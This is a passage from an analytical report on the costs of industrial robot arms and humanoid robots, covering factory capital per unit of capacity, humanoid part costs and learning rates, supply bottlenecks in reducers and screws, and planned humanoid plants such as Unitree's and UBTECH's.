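| ABB Shanghai, opened 2022 | $150m | Factory and research centre | 100,000 arms, planned | $1,500 |
| Efort, Wuhu, announced 2024 | $263m | Factory and headquarters | 100,000 arms, planned | $2,600 |
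| KUKA Shunde, second phase | About $124m, planned | Expansion of a site that also makes components | About 16,000 extra arms, from actual output | About $7,700 |
| FANUC machining factory, 2018 | About $60m | Building only, no production equipment | Parts for 12,000 arms, plus parts for other machines | Under $5,000 |
| FANUC Mibu, first phase, 2016 | About $830m | Motors, amplifiers and machine controllers | 720,000 motors, planned | About $7,000 for six motors |

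The Efort row comes from Yicai Global's *China's Efort Surges After Industrial Robot Maker Unveils Plan for Super Plant*. The two FANUC rows show how much capital making parts can require, in addition to final assembly. FANUC's *Factory Expansion and New Factory Construction* (2018) gives a budget of 6.5 billion yen, excluding machine tools, for a building to machine parts for 1,000 robots a month. Some of that space serves other products, but even half the sum, spread over that capacity, would exceed ABB's whole cost per arm. For the Mibu site, FANUC expected to spend roughly 100 billion yen on capacity for 60,000 motors a month, along with amplifiers and controllers. An ordinary arm needs six motors, one for each joint.

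The assembly plant's cost of $1,500–2,600 per arm is a fair guide to the capital needed only if other companies make the parts. Including the factories that make motors and machined parts probably raises the cost above $10,000 per arm, and that still excludes the steelworks and chip plants further up the supply chain.

These plants can also run below capacity. Around 2021 FANUC was making about 8,000 arms a month, 73% of its capacity of 11,000, according to IFR's *FANUC produces 750,000th robot*. Robot makers could therefore raise output somewhat before building more factory capacity.

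### How many arms factories install and use

Five million robot arms were in use in 2025, according to IFR, 9% more than a year earlier and more than twice as many as seven years before. Installations rose 11% to about 600,000. The number in use grew by only about 410,000, so about 190,000 of the new arms replaced old ones.

China installed 354,000 industrial robots, or 59% of the world total. The United States was next with almost 38,500, followed by Japan with 36,219, South Korea with 30,000 and Germany with just under 25,000. Within China, electronics makers installed 96,400, carmakers 78,900 and the metal and machinery industry 78,700, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026). Chinese brands supplied 55% of the robots installed in China.

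IFR forecasts 655,000 robot installations in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029. This means annual installations would grow by nearly 8% a year from 2025, and at that rate they would take more than nine years to double. The forecast assumes ordinary demand, so it is of little use for estimating how fast robot makers could expand if someone paid them to.

### Why the arm is the cheap part

A working robot arm sits in a cell with a gripper, fixtures, feeders, sensors and safety fencing. Engineers have to design the cell, program it and get it running reliably. IFR's *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* (2026) puts the value of yearly installations at a record $16.7 billion, and factories installed roughly 540,000 arms in 2024, which works out to an average of about $31,000 per arm. By a common rule of thumb, the whole cell costs about three times as much as the arm.

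A hypothetical robot cell has a $30,000 arm and $60,000 of other equipment and engineering, and does the work of one person on each of two shifts. In the United States, those two workers might cost $100,000 a year. Maintenance, power and a share of a technician's time come to $20,000 a year, so the cell saves $80,000 a year and pays for itself in about 14 months. In a Chinese factory, the two workers might cost $30,000 a year and the upkeep $10,000, so the cell would save $20,000 a year and pay for itself in four and a half years.

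If the product changes every year and each change costs $40,000 in new fixtures, grippers and programming, the American cell still pays back in a little over two years, but the Chinese cell loses $20,000 a year and never pays back. Fixed automation therefore suits car bodies, which stay the same for years, much better than phones.

As a rough check against a real plant, Xiaomi spent $330 million to eliminate the need for about 5,700 workers. That is $58,000 per job, or about four years' pay at $15,000 a year. The true payback should be shorter, since a conventional phone plant also costs money to build. To reduce the cost of product changes, Xiaomi also uses modular lines that switch to a new model in ten hours instead of a week, according to Schmidt.

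### Three failed automation drives

Tesla's first Model 3 line, which was expensive compared with its later one in Shanghai, was meant to be the most automated car line in the world. Tesla had planned to reach 5,000 cars a week by the end of 2017, but it built only 2,425 in the whole last quarter of that year. Automated battery-module assembly in Nevada held up production first. At Fremont, Tesla tore out a complicated network of parts conveyors that did not work. A robot meant to lay fibreglass mats on the battery packs could not pick up the fluffy material reliably, and Tesla eventually found that the cars didn't need the mats. In April 2018, Musk conceded that the excessive automation was his mistake and that humans were underrated. Tesla reached 5,000 cars in a week at the end of June, with the help of an extra, more manual assembly line in a tent.

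Foxconn, the Taiwanese company that assembles most iPhones, failed on a larger scale. In 2011 its chairman, Terry Gou, announced a plan for one million robots within three years. By 2016 Foxconn had about 40,000. The plan was unrealistic from the start because factories worldwide installed only about 500,000 arms from 2011 to 2013, and Foxconn made few robots itself. Press reports also blamed arms that were not precise enough for phone assembly. Yearly phone redesigns and low Chinese wages weakened the financial case for robots, as in the hypothetical cell. Foxconn did automate some work, cutting 60,000 jobs in 2016 according to TechSpot, but it employed around a million people.

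Adidas tried to bring shoemaking back to rich countries with two highly automated "Speedfactories", one in Germany and one in the US state of Georgia. Each was designed to make about 500,000 pairs a year, while Adidas sold more than 400 million. In November 2019 Adidas announced that it would close both plants by April 2020 and move some of the technology to suppliers in Asia. The machines could make only a narrow range of shoes, mainly running shoes with knitted uppers, and the plants were far from the rest of the industry's suppliers and know-how.

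### What more capable AI would fix

More capable AI would have helped most with the Model 3 line. Better vision and control might have let the robot handle the mats, though soft materials also need good grippers. An AI system that understood the whole car might have identified the mats as useless, and leaving them out would have been cheaper than improving the robot. It could also have tested the conveyors in simulation before Tesla installed them. ABB already tests changes to its Shanghai plant on a digital twin, a software model of the plant.

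Better software would have helped Foxconn less. An arm's precision depends largely on its gearboxes and frame, although cameras can correct some of the error. Software also couldn't have supplied the 960,000 missing arms. At Adidas, robots that learned new tasks easily could have made more kinds of shoe, but the plants would still have been small and far from their suppliers.

The improvements at FANUC's cabinet plant were the same mixture, made over a longer period. Built-in vision made the robots much more reliable, and AI should bring more gains of this kind. Other improvements were purely physical, such as adding storage between machines to cut waiting, replacing cables that failed with wireless devices, and using machines to clean the dies.

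The savings on engineering could still be large. Suppose AI did all the design and programming for the invented cell at almost no cost, leaving $60,000 upfront for hardware and $15,000 a year for new fixtures and grippers. The American payback would fall to 11 months. The Chinese cell would now make money, but only $5,000 a year, so payback would take 12 years.

For a builder with no human workers to hire, the comparison with wages no longer applies, and what matters is the capital cost per worker replaced. Running day and night, the cell does about four full-time jobs, at a cost of $22,500 per job, or $15,000 if the engineering is free. The hypothetical $30,000 humanoid would cost $7,500 per job, if it could do the work. This suggests that an estimate based on humanoids isn't necessarily too high, at least where a fixed cell works no faster than a person.

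## What a humanoid robot costs and which of its parts are scarce

The $30,000 price for a humanoid in the earlier examples was hypothetical. Real humanoids cost from under $5,000 to several hundred thousand dollars, because the term covers both child-sized research robots and full-size machines meant for factory work. Joints and hands account for most of the cost, and they also contain the parts that suppliers make in the smallest numbers.

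### The parts of the robot

A humanoid has 28 to 44 actuators, according to Humanoid.guide's *The Humanoid Actuation Report* (2026). A rotary actuator turns a joint such as the shoulder or wrist. It contains an electric motor, a reducer, bearings, an encoder that measures the joint's position, and often a sensor that measures twisting force. A linear actuator, usually in the legs, pushes and pulls, and has a screw in place of the reducer. The most demanding type of screw is the planetary roller screw, in which small threaded rollers circle a threaded shaft. It carries heavier loads and lasts longer than an ordinary ball screw.

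*The Humanoid Hardware Value Chain* (Bezold, Moehlenkamp and colleagues, 2026) compares three kinds of reducer for the rotary joints. Planetary reducers have several small gears circling a central one. They are strong and efficient but have some play, which makes fine positioning harder. Strain wave reducers, also called harmonic drives, use a thin metal cup that flexes as it turns. They are compact and have almost no play, but the cup fatigues under heavy loads. Cycloidal reducers use a disc that rolls inside a ring. They withstand shocks well but are expensive to make.

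Robot hands fit many small joints into a small space. Bank of America Institute's *Humanoid robots 101* (2025) reports that they have 6 to 42 degrees of freedom (independent movements), compared with 27 for a human hand. It estimates that a hand with six degrees of freedom can perform 60–70% of a human hand's functions. The functions it can't perform probably include much of the work that factories still leave to people, such as connecting cables.

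The remaining parts are cameras and other sensors, a computer, a battery and a frame made mostly of aluminium or steel. Carmakers and electronics companies already buy similar parts in huge numbers, so these are easier to get.

Bank of America Institute's *Physical AI, part 2* (2026) and McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* both break down the cost of a humanoid robot.

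| Part | Bank of America, forecast for 2030 | McKinsey, robots today |
|---|---|---|
| Actuators | 51% (27% linear, 24% rotary) | 40–60% |
| Hands | 19% | Mostly counted under actuators and sensors |
| Cameras and other sensors | 4% | 10–20% |
| Computer and controls | 10% | 10–15% |
| Battery and power | 4% | 5–10% |
| Frame | Not listed separately | 5–10% |
| Everything else | 12% | 10–15% |

Bank of America expects all the parts of a humanoid robot to cost just under $17,000 in 2030. Based on its percentage breakdown, the linear actuators would cost about $4,600, the rotary actuators $4,100 and the hands $3,200. If the 2030 robot has 14 linear and 16 rotary actuators, as in the bank's 2025 estimate, each linear actuator would cost about $330 and each rotary one about $255.

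### Why the breakdowns disagree

Some of the difference arises because Bank of America counts the hands separately from the actuators, while McKinsey counts most of the hand with them. Actuators and hands together make up 70% of the cost in Bank of America's estimate, compared with at most 60% in McKinsey's. The rest of the gap probably comes from the sensors. Bank of America's robot has one depth camera and one laser scanner, both of which should be cheap by 2030, whereas McKinsey describes current robots, some of which have expensive force and touch sensors.

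The robot's specification also changes the percentages. According to RoboticsTomorrow's *Joint actuators* (2025), actuators make up more than 30% of the parts bill in a robot with five-fingered hands and a powerful computer, but can exceed 50% in a basic model without hands. A high actuator share can therefore mean that the robot has little else in it. (The 40–60% range also appears in many trade publications. RoboHorizon's *The Real Humanoid Robot War Is Fought in the Supply Chain* (2026) gives the same ranges as McKinsey for almost every part, so it is unlikely to be a separate estimate.)

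Estimates of a humanoid's total cost differ much more than estimates of each part's share of it. McKinsey puts the parts for a typical humanoid at $30,000–150,000. Bezold and colleagues priced low-, mid- and high-cost robots from parts that a European company could buy in small quantities in 2026, and found that hands were the most expensive item. The most sophisticated hands, with about 24 degrees of freedom, cost more than $70,000, twice Bank of America's estimate for an entire Chinese-built robot in 2025. Bank of America assumed a simple hand with six degrees of freedom.

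Bezold and colleagues found that actuator parts from leading manufacturers cost up to ten times as much as the cheapest ones, but that the cheapest ones, while able to move a demonstration robot, aren't good enough for real work. In their own tests of two-legged robots, the joints wore out, overheated and wasted energy. An estimate of what it costs to replace a worker with a robot should therefore use the prices of the more expensive parts, unless cheap ones become much more durable.

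None of these totals covers assembly. Roland Berger's *Humanoid robots 2026* (2026) has an optimistic scenario for 2035 in which robot makers spend $223 billion on parts and $113 billion on assembly, overheads, energy and labour. In that scenario, making a robot costs about 1.5 times as much as its parts. At that ratio, Bank of America's robot, with $35,000 of parts, would cost about $52,000 to produce, before any profit.

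### Buying parts outside China

The best-known estimate of what Chinese suppliers save comes from the bank Morgan Stanley. Trader Joe (2026), in *Humanoid Buy #2*, reports that the bank put a humanoid's parts at about $46,000 in 2025 with the Chinese supply chain and nearly $130,000 without it. RoboHorizon links both figures to the second generation of Optimus, Tesla's humanoid. OODA Loop's *World to host 3 billion humanoid robots by 2060* gives Bank of America's estimate for the same robot as $50,000–60,000, which is fairly close to Morgan Stanley's lower figure.

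The nearly threefold price gap means that Chinese parts are about 65% cheaper on average. This is near the top of the 30–70% range that Humanoid.guide (2026) gives for China's cost advantage in individual precision parts. Roland Berger similarly expects export controls to make critical parts two to three times as expensive for companies that can't use Chinese ones.

The premium should shrink if Western suppliers produce at scale, because they now make many of these parts in small batches, which raises prices. Fortune (2026), reporting on Bank of America's work, contrasts a $35,000 Chinese robot with Western-built ones that cost $90,000–100,000. But the bank's own text describes the more expensive robots only as pilot-stage, so an unknown part of the difference comes from low volume rather than location. A builder with full-size parts factories in the United States would probably pay well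 under three times the Chinese price, but would first have to pay for the factories.

### Small research robots and full-size ones

Unitree, based in Hangzhou, sells the cheapest well-known humanoids. China Money Network's *China’s Dominance in the Robotics Industry and the Rise of Humanoid Robots* (2026) gives prices below $5,000, which fits the company's smallest model, the child-sized R1. An earlier McKinsey article, *Humanoid robots*, found that Unitree's low-priced humanoids had few safety features and could carry almost nothing, so they suit research and demonstrations but not industrial work.

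| Robot | Approximate size | Amount | What the amount is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unitree R1 | 120 cm, 25 kg | Under $5,000 | Selling price |
| Unitree G1 | 130 cm, 35 kg | 99,000 yuan (about $14,500) | Selling price, basic version |
| Unitree H1 | 180 cm, 47 kg | About $90,000 | Selling price at launch in 2023 |
| 1X NEO | 168 cm, 30 kg | $20,000, or $499 a month | Early-access price |
| Tesla Optimus V3 | Full size | Above $60,000 | Estimated production cost, late 2026 |
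| Tesla Optimus | Full size | $20,000 | Target |
| Roland Berger's advanced robot | 165–180 cm, 65–80 kg | $20,000–30,000 | Forecast price in 2035 |
| Roland Berger's entry-level robot | 120–140 cm, 30–40 kg | $8,000–10,000 | Forecast price in 2035 |

Unitree makes a gross profit on its robots despite their low prices. CnTechPost's *Humanoid robots to consolidate China's export dominance, Morgan Stanley says* (2026) gives an average selling price of about $25,000 and a gross margin of roughly 60%, which implies a production cost of around $10,000. The prospectus from Unitree Robotics (2026) reports a similar margin of 59.45% for the first nine months of 2025, although that figure also covers its four-legged robots. Unitree sells mostly small humanoids, so this is good evidence that a company can make a small humanoid for around $10,000 today, but weak evidence about the cost of full-size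 ones.

Unitree is unusual in making a profit. *China's humanoid robot race, Part 2* (Li, 2026) reports that much of the industry is unprofitable while it cuts prices, and that the profits are going to suppliers, especially makers of hands. Some robots may therefore be selling for less than they cost to make. The price war has also reached the suppliers. *China's price war cuts humanoid robot hand costs in half* (Liao, 2026) reports that hands have become much cheaper, but the prices of high-precision parts have been harder to bring down.

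Western prices also need careful interpretation. *First US Integrated Humanoid Robot Factory To Build 100,000 NEO Robots* gives a price of $20,000 for NEO, a home robot from the American-Norwegian company 1X. This is an introductory price, and 1X has not shown that it covers the cost. NEO is also very light for its height, and Bezold and colleagues describe it as a home assistant that people at first control remotely. At the high end, The Robot Report cites one leading developer whose robots cost several hundred thousand dollars each.

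The most useful current figure for a factory robot is Counterpoint Research's estimate that the third version of Tesla's Optimus costs more than $60,000 to make in the second half of 2026. Its new hands, which have 22 degrees of freedom, account for nearly 20% of the parts. Tesla is aiming for $20,000 in mass production, a target Musk has tied to an output of more than a million robots a year. Chinese industry insiders quoted by Sun in *Tesla can’t make Optimus robot for US$20,000 without China, humanoid experts say* doubt that Tesla can reach it without Chinese parts.

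The hands also make a robot more expensive to maintain. Roland Berger found that advanced hands last less than a year in volume use. If the hands account for 20% of a robot's $60,000 cost, a new pair costs about $12,000. A robot that works for three years would need at least two replacement pairs, adding at least $24,000 to its original cost.

Short battery life is cheaper to fix. Current robots run for two to four hours on a charge, according to Bezold and colleagues, so a robot working around the clock has to swap packs or stop to recharge. Based on Bank of America's breakdown of parts costs, the whole energy system would cost about $700 in 2030, and three extra packs would add just over a tenth to the total cost of parts.

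### How far learning could cut the cost

Forecasts of cheap humanoids usually rest on the learning rate. If the rate is r and cumulative production doubles n times, the formula is:

final cost = starting cost × (1 − r)^n

The number of doublings, n, is the base-2 logarithm of the factor by which cumulative production grows. A thousandfold increase is almost exactly ten doublings, since 2^10 is 1,024.

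Todd starts with a robot that costs $100,000 and an industry that makes about 10,000 a year. He uses a learning rate of 20%, the figure for solar panels, and assumes production grows a thousandfold. Ten cuts of 20% leave 10.7% of the original cost, or about $10,700, which he rounds to $10,000. He also notes that estimates for other industries run from 5% to 40%. Over ten doublings, that range matters enormously:

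| Learning rate | Cost after ten doublings, from $100,000 | From $35,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $59,900 | $21,000 |
| 10% | $34,900 | $12,200 |
| 15% | $19,700 | $6,900 |
| 20% | $10,700 | $3,800 |
| 30% | $2,800 | $990 |
| 40% | $600 | $210 |

Bank of America's forecasts imply a rate near the bottom of Todd's range. It expects yearly shipments to rise from 20,000 in 2025 to 1.2 million in 2030, which would take the total built since 2024 from 23,000 to about 2.9 million, or seven doublings. Over the same period, it expects the parts bill to fall from $35,000 to $17,000, or roughly 10% per doubling.

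Learning will probably be slower than in solar power, because many of a humanoid's parts are already mass-produced for other products and their makers have done much of their learning. For example, a thousandfold rise in humanoid output would add about 1% to world battery output, which would hardly change the price of a battery. Even production of strain wave reducers would not double ten times. Denain and Rivière put world output at about 12 million a year, and their figures imply 12 in each robot. Ten million humanoids would need 120 million, about ten times today's output. If cumulative production rose in the same proportion as yearly output, it would double about three and a half times. At a 20% learning rate, that would cut the reducer's cost by a little over half, compared with about 90% for ten doublings.

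Todd's $10,000 may still be about right for the parts of a full-size robot, because his starting point was too high. If the parts start at Bank of America's $35,000 and their cost falls 10% with each doubling of cumulative production, they would cost $12,200 after ten doublings. Roland Berger's separate part-by-part estimate is $11,000 for the parts of an advanced robot in 2035. Adding 50% for assembly and overheads gives a production cost of about $16,000–18,000. Tesla's target also looks plausible at this learning rate. If its first thousand robots cost $60,000 each, the millionth would cost about $21,000.

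These are forecasts for a time when companies have already built millions of robots. The first million would cost considerably more on average.

### Whether a lighter robot must be cheaper

Todd thinks the cost of a humanoid could eventually fall another tenfold, to $1,000, because it contains about 10% of the material in a car. He doubles this to $2,000 in case the parts for fine movement stay hard to make.

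This step treats cost as proportional to weight, but a robot's parts cost over ten times as much per kilogram as a car. A car that weighs 1,500 kg and costs $15,000 to make costs $10 per kilogram. Roland Berger's advanced robot, with $11,000 of parts in 65–80 kg, comes to about $140–170 per kilogram in 2035, after the industry has reached mass production. Its entry-level robot comes to about $100–130. Even the Unitree R1, the cheapest humanoid in the table, sells for nearly $200 per kilogram. The higher cost per kilogram cancels the whole saving from lower weight, so Todd's allowance for fine movement would have to be around tenfold instead of twofold.

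Weight is a better guide to cost when comparing humanoids with each other. Roland Berger's entry-level robot weighs about half as much as its advanced one, and its parts cost 35% as much. A smaller robot needs weaker motors and less metal, but the entry-level model also has simpler hands and can do less.

The $2,000 robot is physically possible, since the raw metal and plastic in a humanoid probably cost a few hundred dollars, but it would take a very long run of production. Getting from $11,000 to $2,000 at a 20% learning rate takes between seven and eight more doublings of cumulative output, or about 200 times the output that produced the $11,000 robot. Bank of America forecasts that manufacturers will have built almost 30 million humanoids by the end of 2035, so this would mean building nearly six billion. At a 10% learning rate it would take 16 doublings, which is more robots than anyone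 could use.

### Which parts run out first

Price forecasts assume that suppliers can deliver. Denain and Rivière calculated their limit of about 500,000 humanoids a year by dividing the world's yearly output of each part by the number used in one robot. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers a year, enough for 500,000 humanoids at six per robot. It also makes about 2 million cycloidal reducers, enough for the same number of humanoids at four per robot.

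| Part | Humanoids a year that current world output could supply |
|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal reducers | 500,000 |
| Strain wave reducers | 1,000,000 |
| Torque sensors | 1,250,000 |
| High-resolution encoders | 1,250,000 |
| Planetary roller screws | 1,500,000 |
| Ball screws or lead screws | 2,500,000 |
| Motion controllers | 3,750,000 |
| Servo motors | 4,545,000 |

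Cameras, ordinary bearings, batteries and wiring are so plentiful that they don't matter at this scale.

These ceilings are rough. Industrial arms, machine tools and other products already use these reducers, so the number available to humanoid makers is well below the total. The figure for strain wave reducers may also be too high. The world makes about 570,000 robot arms a year, which at six reducers each need only about 3.4 million reducers of all types. If the 12 million figure is right, other industries must buy most of them. But Denain and Rivière note that public data on some parts are poor, and their estimates for screws, sensors and motors are probably too low.

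Designers can also avoid a scarce part. Bank of America's robot uses strain wave reducers in all 16 rotary joints, so it needs no planetary or cycloidal ones. A supply of 12 million strain wave reducers a year would limit production to 750,000 of these robots. Some makers may use planetary reducers in the legs, where they are cheaper and resist impacts better, or replace roller screws with ball screws. Others may leave out linear actuators. Such changes could raise the limit on production somewhat, but not tenfold, because every design needs precision gears or screws in about 30 joints.

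Dexterous hands increase the number of parts each robot needs. The robot in Denain and Rivière's calculation has fairly simple hands. They write that the current Optimus has roughly 50 actuators per hand, and that similar designs could triple the number of reducers in each robot, or more. McKinsey counts 50 actuators in the two hands together, or 25 per hand, which fits better with Counterpoint's 22 degrees of freedom per hand. Adding these to the 28 actuators McKinsey counts in the body brings the total to 78, or 2.8 times as many.

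Finger reducers are much smaller than those in a hip or knee, and existing factories may not be able to make them in quantity, so tripling the number of reducers per robot does not simply cut the production ceiling to a third. The limit set by body-joint reducers would stay the same, and the supply of finger reducers would set a second, possibly lower limit. Current hands also have short lives, so replacements would add to the demand for finger reducers. If hands last a year, a working fleet of a million robots needs a million new pairs every year, even if nobody builds another robot.

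Denain and Rivière don't expect hands to limit early growth, because warehouses and light manufacturing have many jobs that need little dexterity. They also point to Physical Intelligence, an American robotics company whose software has done precise tasks with simple grippers. Their argument is fair for the first million robots but weaker for replacing all the workers in a supply chain, which would include those whose jobs need good hands.

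### How quickly suppliers could expand

In an ordinary market, Denain and Rivière think it reasonable to expect reducer output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030, in line with suppliers' current plans. If demand suddenly became enormous, they think output could plausibly grow 10–30-fold, enough for 5–15 million humanoids a year. They expect Chinese companies to drive this growth by accepting lower margins and investing aggressively, as those companies did in solar panels and batteries.

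China's recent record partly supports them. According to The Body Problem, the Chinese manufacturer Leaderdrive has roughly tripled its share of China's strain wave reducer market since 2018, and another company, Han's Motion, made more than 80,000 units in 2023. Chinese makers have a 42% share in strain wave reducers, according to Humanoid.guide. The Japanese company Nabtesco still has 65% of the market for the large cycloidal reducers used in industrial arms.

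McKinsey is more cautious and considers strain wave reducers structurally harder to scale than electronics, because each production line needs its own tooling, precise measuring equipment and lengthy testing before customers accept the parts. It is more concerned about roller screws, which have few suppliers, long delivery times and hardly any substitutes for the heaviest loads. Roland Berger found that most of the smaller suppliers are still testing their products and need at least one or two years to reach mass production. Many hesitate to invest because robot makers can't promise them steady orders.

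A guaranteed buyer would remove that hesitation but not the shortage of high-precision grinding machines, which finish the threads of roller screws and some reducer parts. Bank of America noted in 2025 that a few European and Japanese companies dominate the production of these machines, and Bezold and colleagues also name them as a limit on expansion. The makers of grinding machines would have to expand before the parts makers could. A tenfold increase in reducers within three years therefore seems possible only if the grinding machine makers start early or Chinese firms learn to build comparable machines.

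Counterpoint reports that Tesla's main suppliers are adding capacity for a planned 20,000 Optimus robots a week. That is just over a million a year, twice the ceiling that Denain and Rivière calculated for world production.

### What more parts capacity would cost

Leaderdrive's investment plans are the clearest evidence of what reducer capacity costs. When the company listed in Shanghai in 2020, it planned to spend about 480 million yuan ($70 million) on capacity for 500,000 strain wave reducers a year, or roughly $140 per reducer of yearly capacity. In 2022 it announced a second project of about 2 billion yuan ($290 million) for another million reducers and 200,000 complete actuators. This works out to less than $290 per reducer of yearly capacity, because some of the money was for the actuators.

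At $140–290 per reducer, the factory investment per humanoid of yearly capacity would be about $2,200–4,600 for Bank of America's robot, which has 16 reducers, and about $3,100–6,400 for Denain and Rivière's, which has 22. Using the 22-reducer robot, raising reducer supply from enough for 500,000 humanoids a year to enough for 5 million would cost roughly $14–29 billion. The cost may be somewhat higher, since cycloidal reducers are larger and harder to machine.

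Actuator makers have announced bigger investments that are harder to interpret. In January 2024 Tuopu, a Chinese car-parts company, announced plans to invest 5 billion yuan ($700 million) in a base for robot drive systems. Sanhua, another car-parts supplier, announced plans that month to invest at least 3.8 billion yuan ($530 million) in a base for actuators and controllers. Both sums include research and development. Together the two bases would cost about $12,000 per robot of yearly capacity if they supplied 100,000 robots a year, or $1,200 if they supplied a million. The actual figure will be unclear until the companies report how many actuators the plants make.

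A rougher method covers all the moving parts, including the screws and hands. Leaderdrive was selling its reducers for a little under 2,000 yuan around the time of its listing, so its two projects required about $0.50 to $1 of investment for each dollar of yearly sales. Bank of America's 2030 robot has about $12,000 of actuators and hands. At Leaderdrive's ratio, the factories to make them would cost $6,000–12,000 for each humanoid they could supply per year. If these parts make up the same share of the cost of the $35,000 robot of 2025, the range would be about $12,000–25,000. Roller screws may need more investment per dollar of sales than Leaderdrive's reducers because grinding them is slow, while motors probably need less.

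This is similar to the cost of the motor and machining plants for industrial arms, and probably as large as the cost of the humanoid assembly plant. It covers only the companies that sell joints and hands to the robot maker. At the American manufacturing average of $2.10 of capital per dollar of value added, the plants behind all $17,000 of parts, including those that make steel, magnets and electronics, would cost about $36,000 per humanoid of yearly capacity.

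### Magnets and chips

The motors need strong permanent magnets made with rare-earth metals. China controls about 69% of the mining and 90% of the processing of these metals, according to McKinsey, and Musk has blamed magnet supply for problems with Optimus production. The difficulty is mostly political. A humanoid needs perhaps 3 kg of these magnets, so ten million robots would need 30,000 tonnes, around a tenth of annual world production. Bank of America did not expect magnets to become a bottleneck in the near term, but a builder cut off from China would have to pay for new refineries as well as magnet plants.

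Chinese robot makers, in turn, depend on the United States for chips. Most humanoids use standard computer modules, usually from Nvidia, and Bank of America warned that Chinese companies could lose access to them. McKinsey sees no general shortage of the chips inside robots, but it finds that the industry lacks a standard, safety-certified computer for coordinating dozens of joints, so each company now has to put together its own.

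## Humanoid robot factories: money, planned capacity and actual output

Companies have announced plants that would together make more than 11 million humanoids a year, but the world made roughly 13,000–20,000 in 2025. The cost of assembly plants explains little of this gap, because in China a plant that assembles humanoids from bought parts seems to cost only $500–1,600 per robot of yearly capacity. Unfinished designs, immature suppliers and a shortage of jobs that current robots can do explain more of it.

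### The main plants

| Plant | Capital cost | Floor area | Planned yearly capacity | Status | Known output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla Fremont, California | Not reported separately | Space of the former Model S and X lines | 1 million | Early ramp, October 2026 | Several hundred a week, August 2026 |
| Tesla Texas | Not reported separately | Unknown | 10 million, long term | Under construction | None |
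| UBTECH Liuzhou, China | Unknown | 14,000 m² | 10,000 | Opened September 2026 | Unknown |
| Unitree's new base, Hangzhou | 624m yuan ($92m), planned | 78,690 m² | 75,000, plus 115,000 four-legged robots, in press reports | Two-year project | None yet |
| Agility's RoboFab, Oregon | Unknown | 6,500 m² | 10,000 | Operating | 150–500 a year |

Several other companies have announced capacities without giving a usable cost figure. Figure, a Californian start-up, said in March 2025 that its first line could make up to 12,000 humanoids a year. In August 2025 Hyundai, which owns the robot maker Boston Dynamics, announced an American factory for 30,000 robots a year, as part of a $26 billion programme that also covers cars and steel. 1X plans to build 100,000 of its NEO home robots in the United States.

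### Unitree's $92 million base

Unitree's is the only one of these plants with a detailed budget. Its share offering assigns 624 million yuan to a new manufacturing base, according to Global Times' *Unitree Robotics kicks off STAR market IPO pricing* (2026). Press reports put the base's yearly capacity at 75,000 humanoids and 115,000 quadrupeds (four-legged robots). Dividing the budget by the combined 190,000 robots gives about 3,300 yuan ($480) per robot of yearly capacity, around a third of the figure for ABB's industrial arms.

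Unitree's budget for the base lists the costs, the floor area and a two-year schedule, but no capacity, so the sum may not cover the capacity for all 190,000 robots. That figure could include robots made in the factories Unitree already leases, in which case the new capacity would cost more per robot than the sum divided by 190,000.

| Item in the budget | Million yuan | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Buying the site | 309 | 50% |
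| Equipment | 209 | 33% |
| Contingency | 26 | 4% |
| Working capital | 80 | 13% |

Capital cost excludes working capital, which is money to start operations rather than a lasting asset. Without it, the figure falls to about 2,900 yuan ($420) per robot. Equipment accounts for 1,100 yuan ($160) of that, which covers automated assembly lines, inspection instruments and a warehouse system. Such a small budget suggests that the plant mostly assembles and tests parts made elsewhere.

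Unitree designs its own joints but buys machined parts and electronics from other companies, whose factories are not included in its 624 million yuan factory budget. The plants that make joints and hands for a full-size humanoid probably cost $6,000–12,000 per robot of yearly capacity, more than ten times the figure for Unitree's factory. The factory budget also excludes product development, for which Unitree has allocated 2.02 billion yuan of the offering to AI models, 1.11 billion to robot bodies and 445 million to new products. Unitree plans to spend 655 million yuan on buying and fitting out a research centre, more than it has budgeted for the factory.

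The product mix also lowers the figure. Three-fifths of the 190,000 robots are quadrupeds, which are simpler to build, and most of Unitree's humanoids are small. Assigning the whole budget to the humanoids gives about 8,300 yuan ($1,200) of plant for each one. This is an upper limit if the reported capacity is right, because the quadrupeds also take up space and equipment.

Floor area gives another estimate of the cost for full-size robots. Unitree's base costs about $1,170 per square metre. Denain and Rivière expect a humanoid plant to make about one robot a year per square metre, and UBTECH plans 0.7 at Liuzhou. At those densities, a building at Unitree's price would cost $1,200–1,600 per robot of yearly capacity. This is close to the $1,700 from scaling Hyundai's car plant by weight, although the Hyundai figure is based on American costs. Larger robots may need heavier lifting gear and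 longer tests, so the real figure could be somewhat higher.

Unitree will need many more customers to use the base's full capacity. It shipped more than 5,500 humanoids in 2025, about 7% of the reported capacity of 75,000 a year. It sold just over 33,000 quadrupeds in the three years from 2023 to 2025, according to the China Securities Journal (张, 2026, *宇树科技73天过会 人形机器人第一股将至*), compared with a reported capacity of 115,000 a year. Unitree's revenue more than quadrupled in 2025, but the company expected growth of only 36–45% in the first half of 2026. At 45% a year, humanoid shipments would take seven years to reach 75,000. Shipments are probably growing faster than revenue because prices are falling, but the base, which takes two years to build, could still be finished well before Unitree needs all its capacity.

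### One robot every ten minutes

UBTECH, a Shenzhen robot maker, opened its plant in Liuzhou, southern China, on 12 September 2026. According to Gasgoo's *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes* (2026), the plant makes the company's industrial humanoids, with a planned capacity of just over 10,000 a year and a robot leaving the line every ten minutes.

At six robots an hour, UBTECH would need about 1,670 hours to make 10,000 robots, which is less than the roughly 2,000 hours a year that one full-time shift provides. It could therefore raise output by adding shifts, without any new construction.

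| Hours a year | Robots a year | Robots per m² | Floor area for 10 million robots a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,670 (planned output) | 10,000 | 0.7 | 14.0 million m² |
| 2,000 (one full shift) | 12,000 | 0.9 | 11.7 million m² |
| 4,000 (two shifts) | 24,000 | 1.7 | 5.8 million m² |
| 6,000 (three shifts, with stoppages) | 36,000 | 2.6 | 3.9 million m² |
| 8,760 (every hour of the year) | 52,600 | 3.8 | 2.7 million m² |

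One robot every ten minutes may be the line's best pace rather than its average. If the line averages a robot every 20 minutes, UBTECH needs almost two shifts to make 10,000, and three shifts would make only 18,000. At the ten-minute pace, a plant running 6,000 hours would use more than three times as many reducers as the planned output requires, so UBTECH's suppliers would have to expand even if UBTECH did not expand its own plant.

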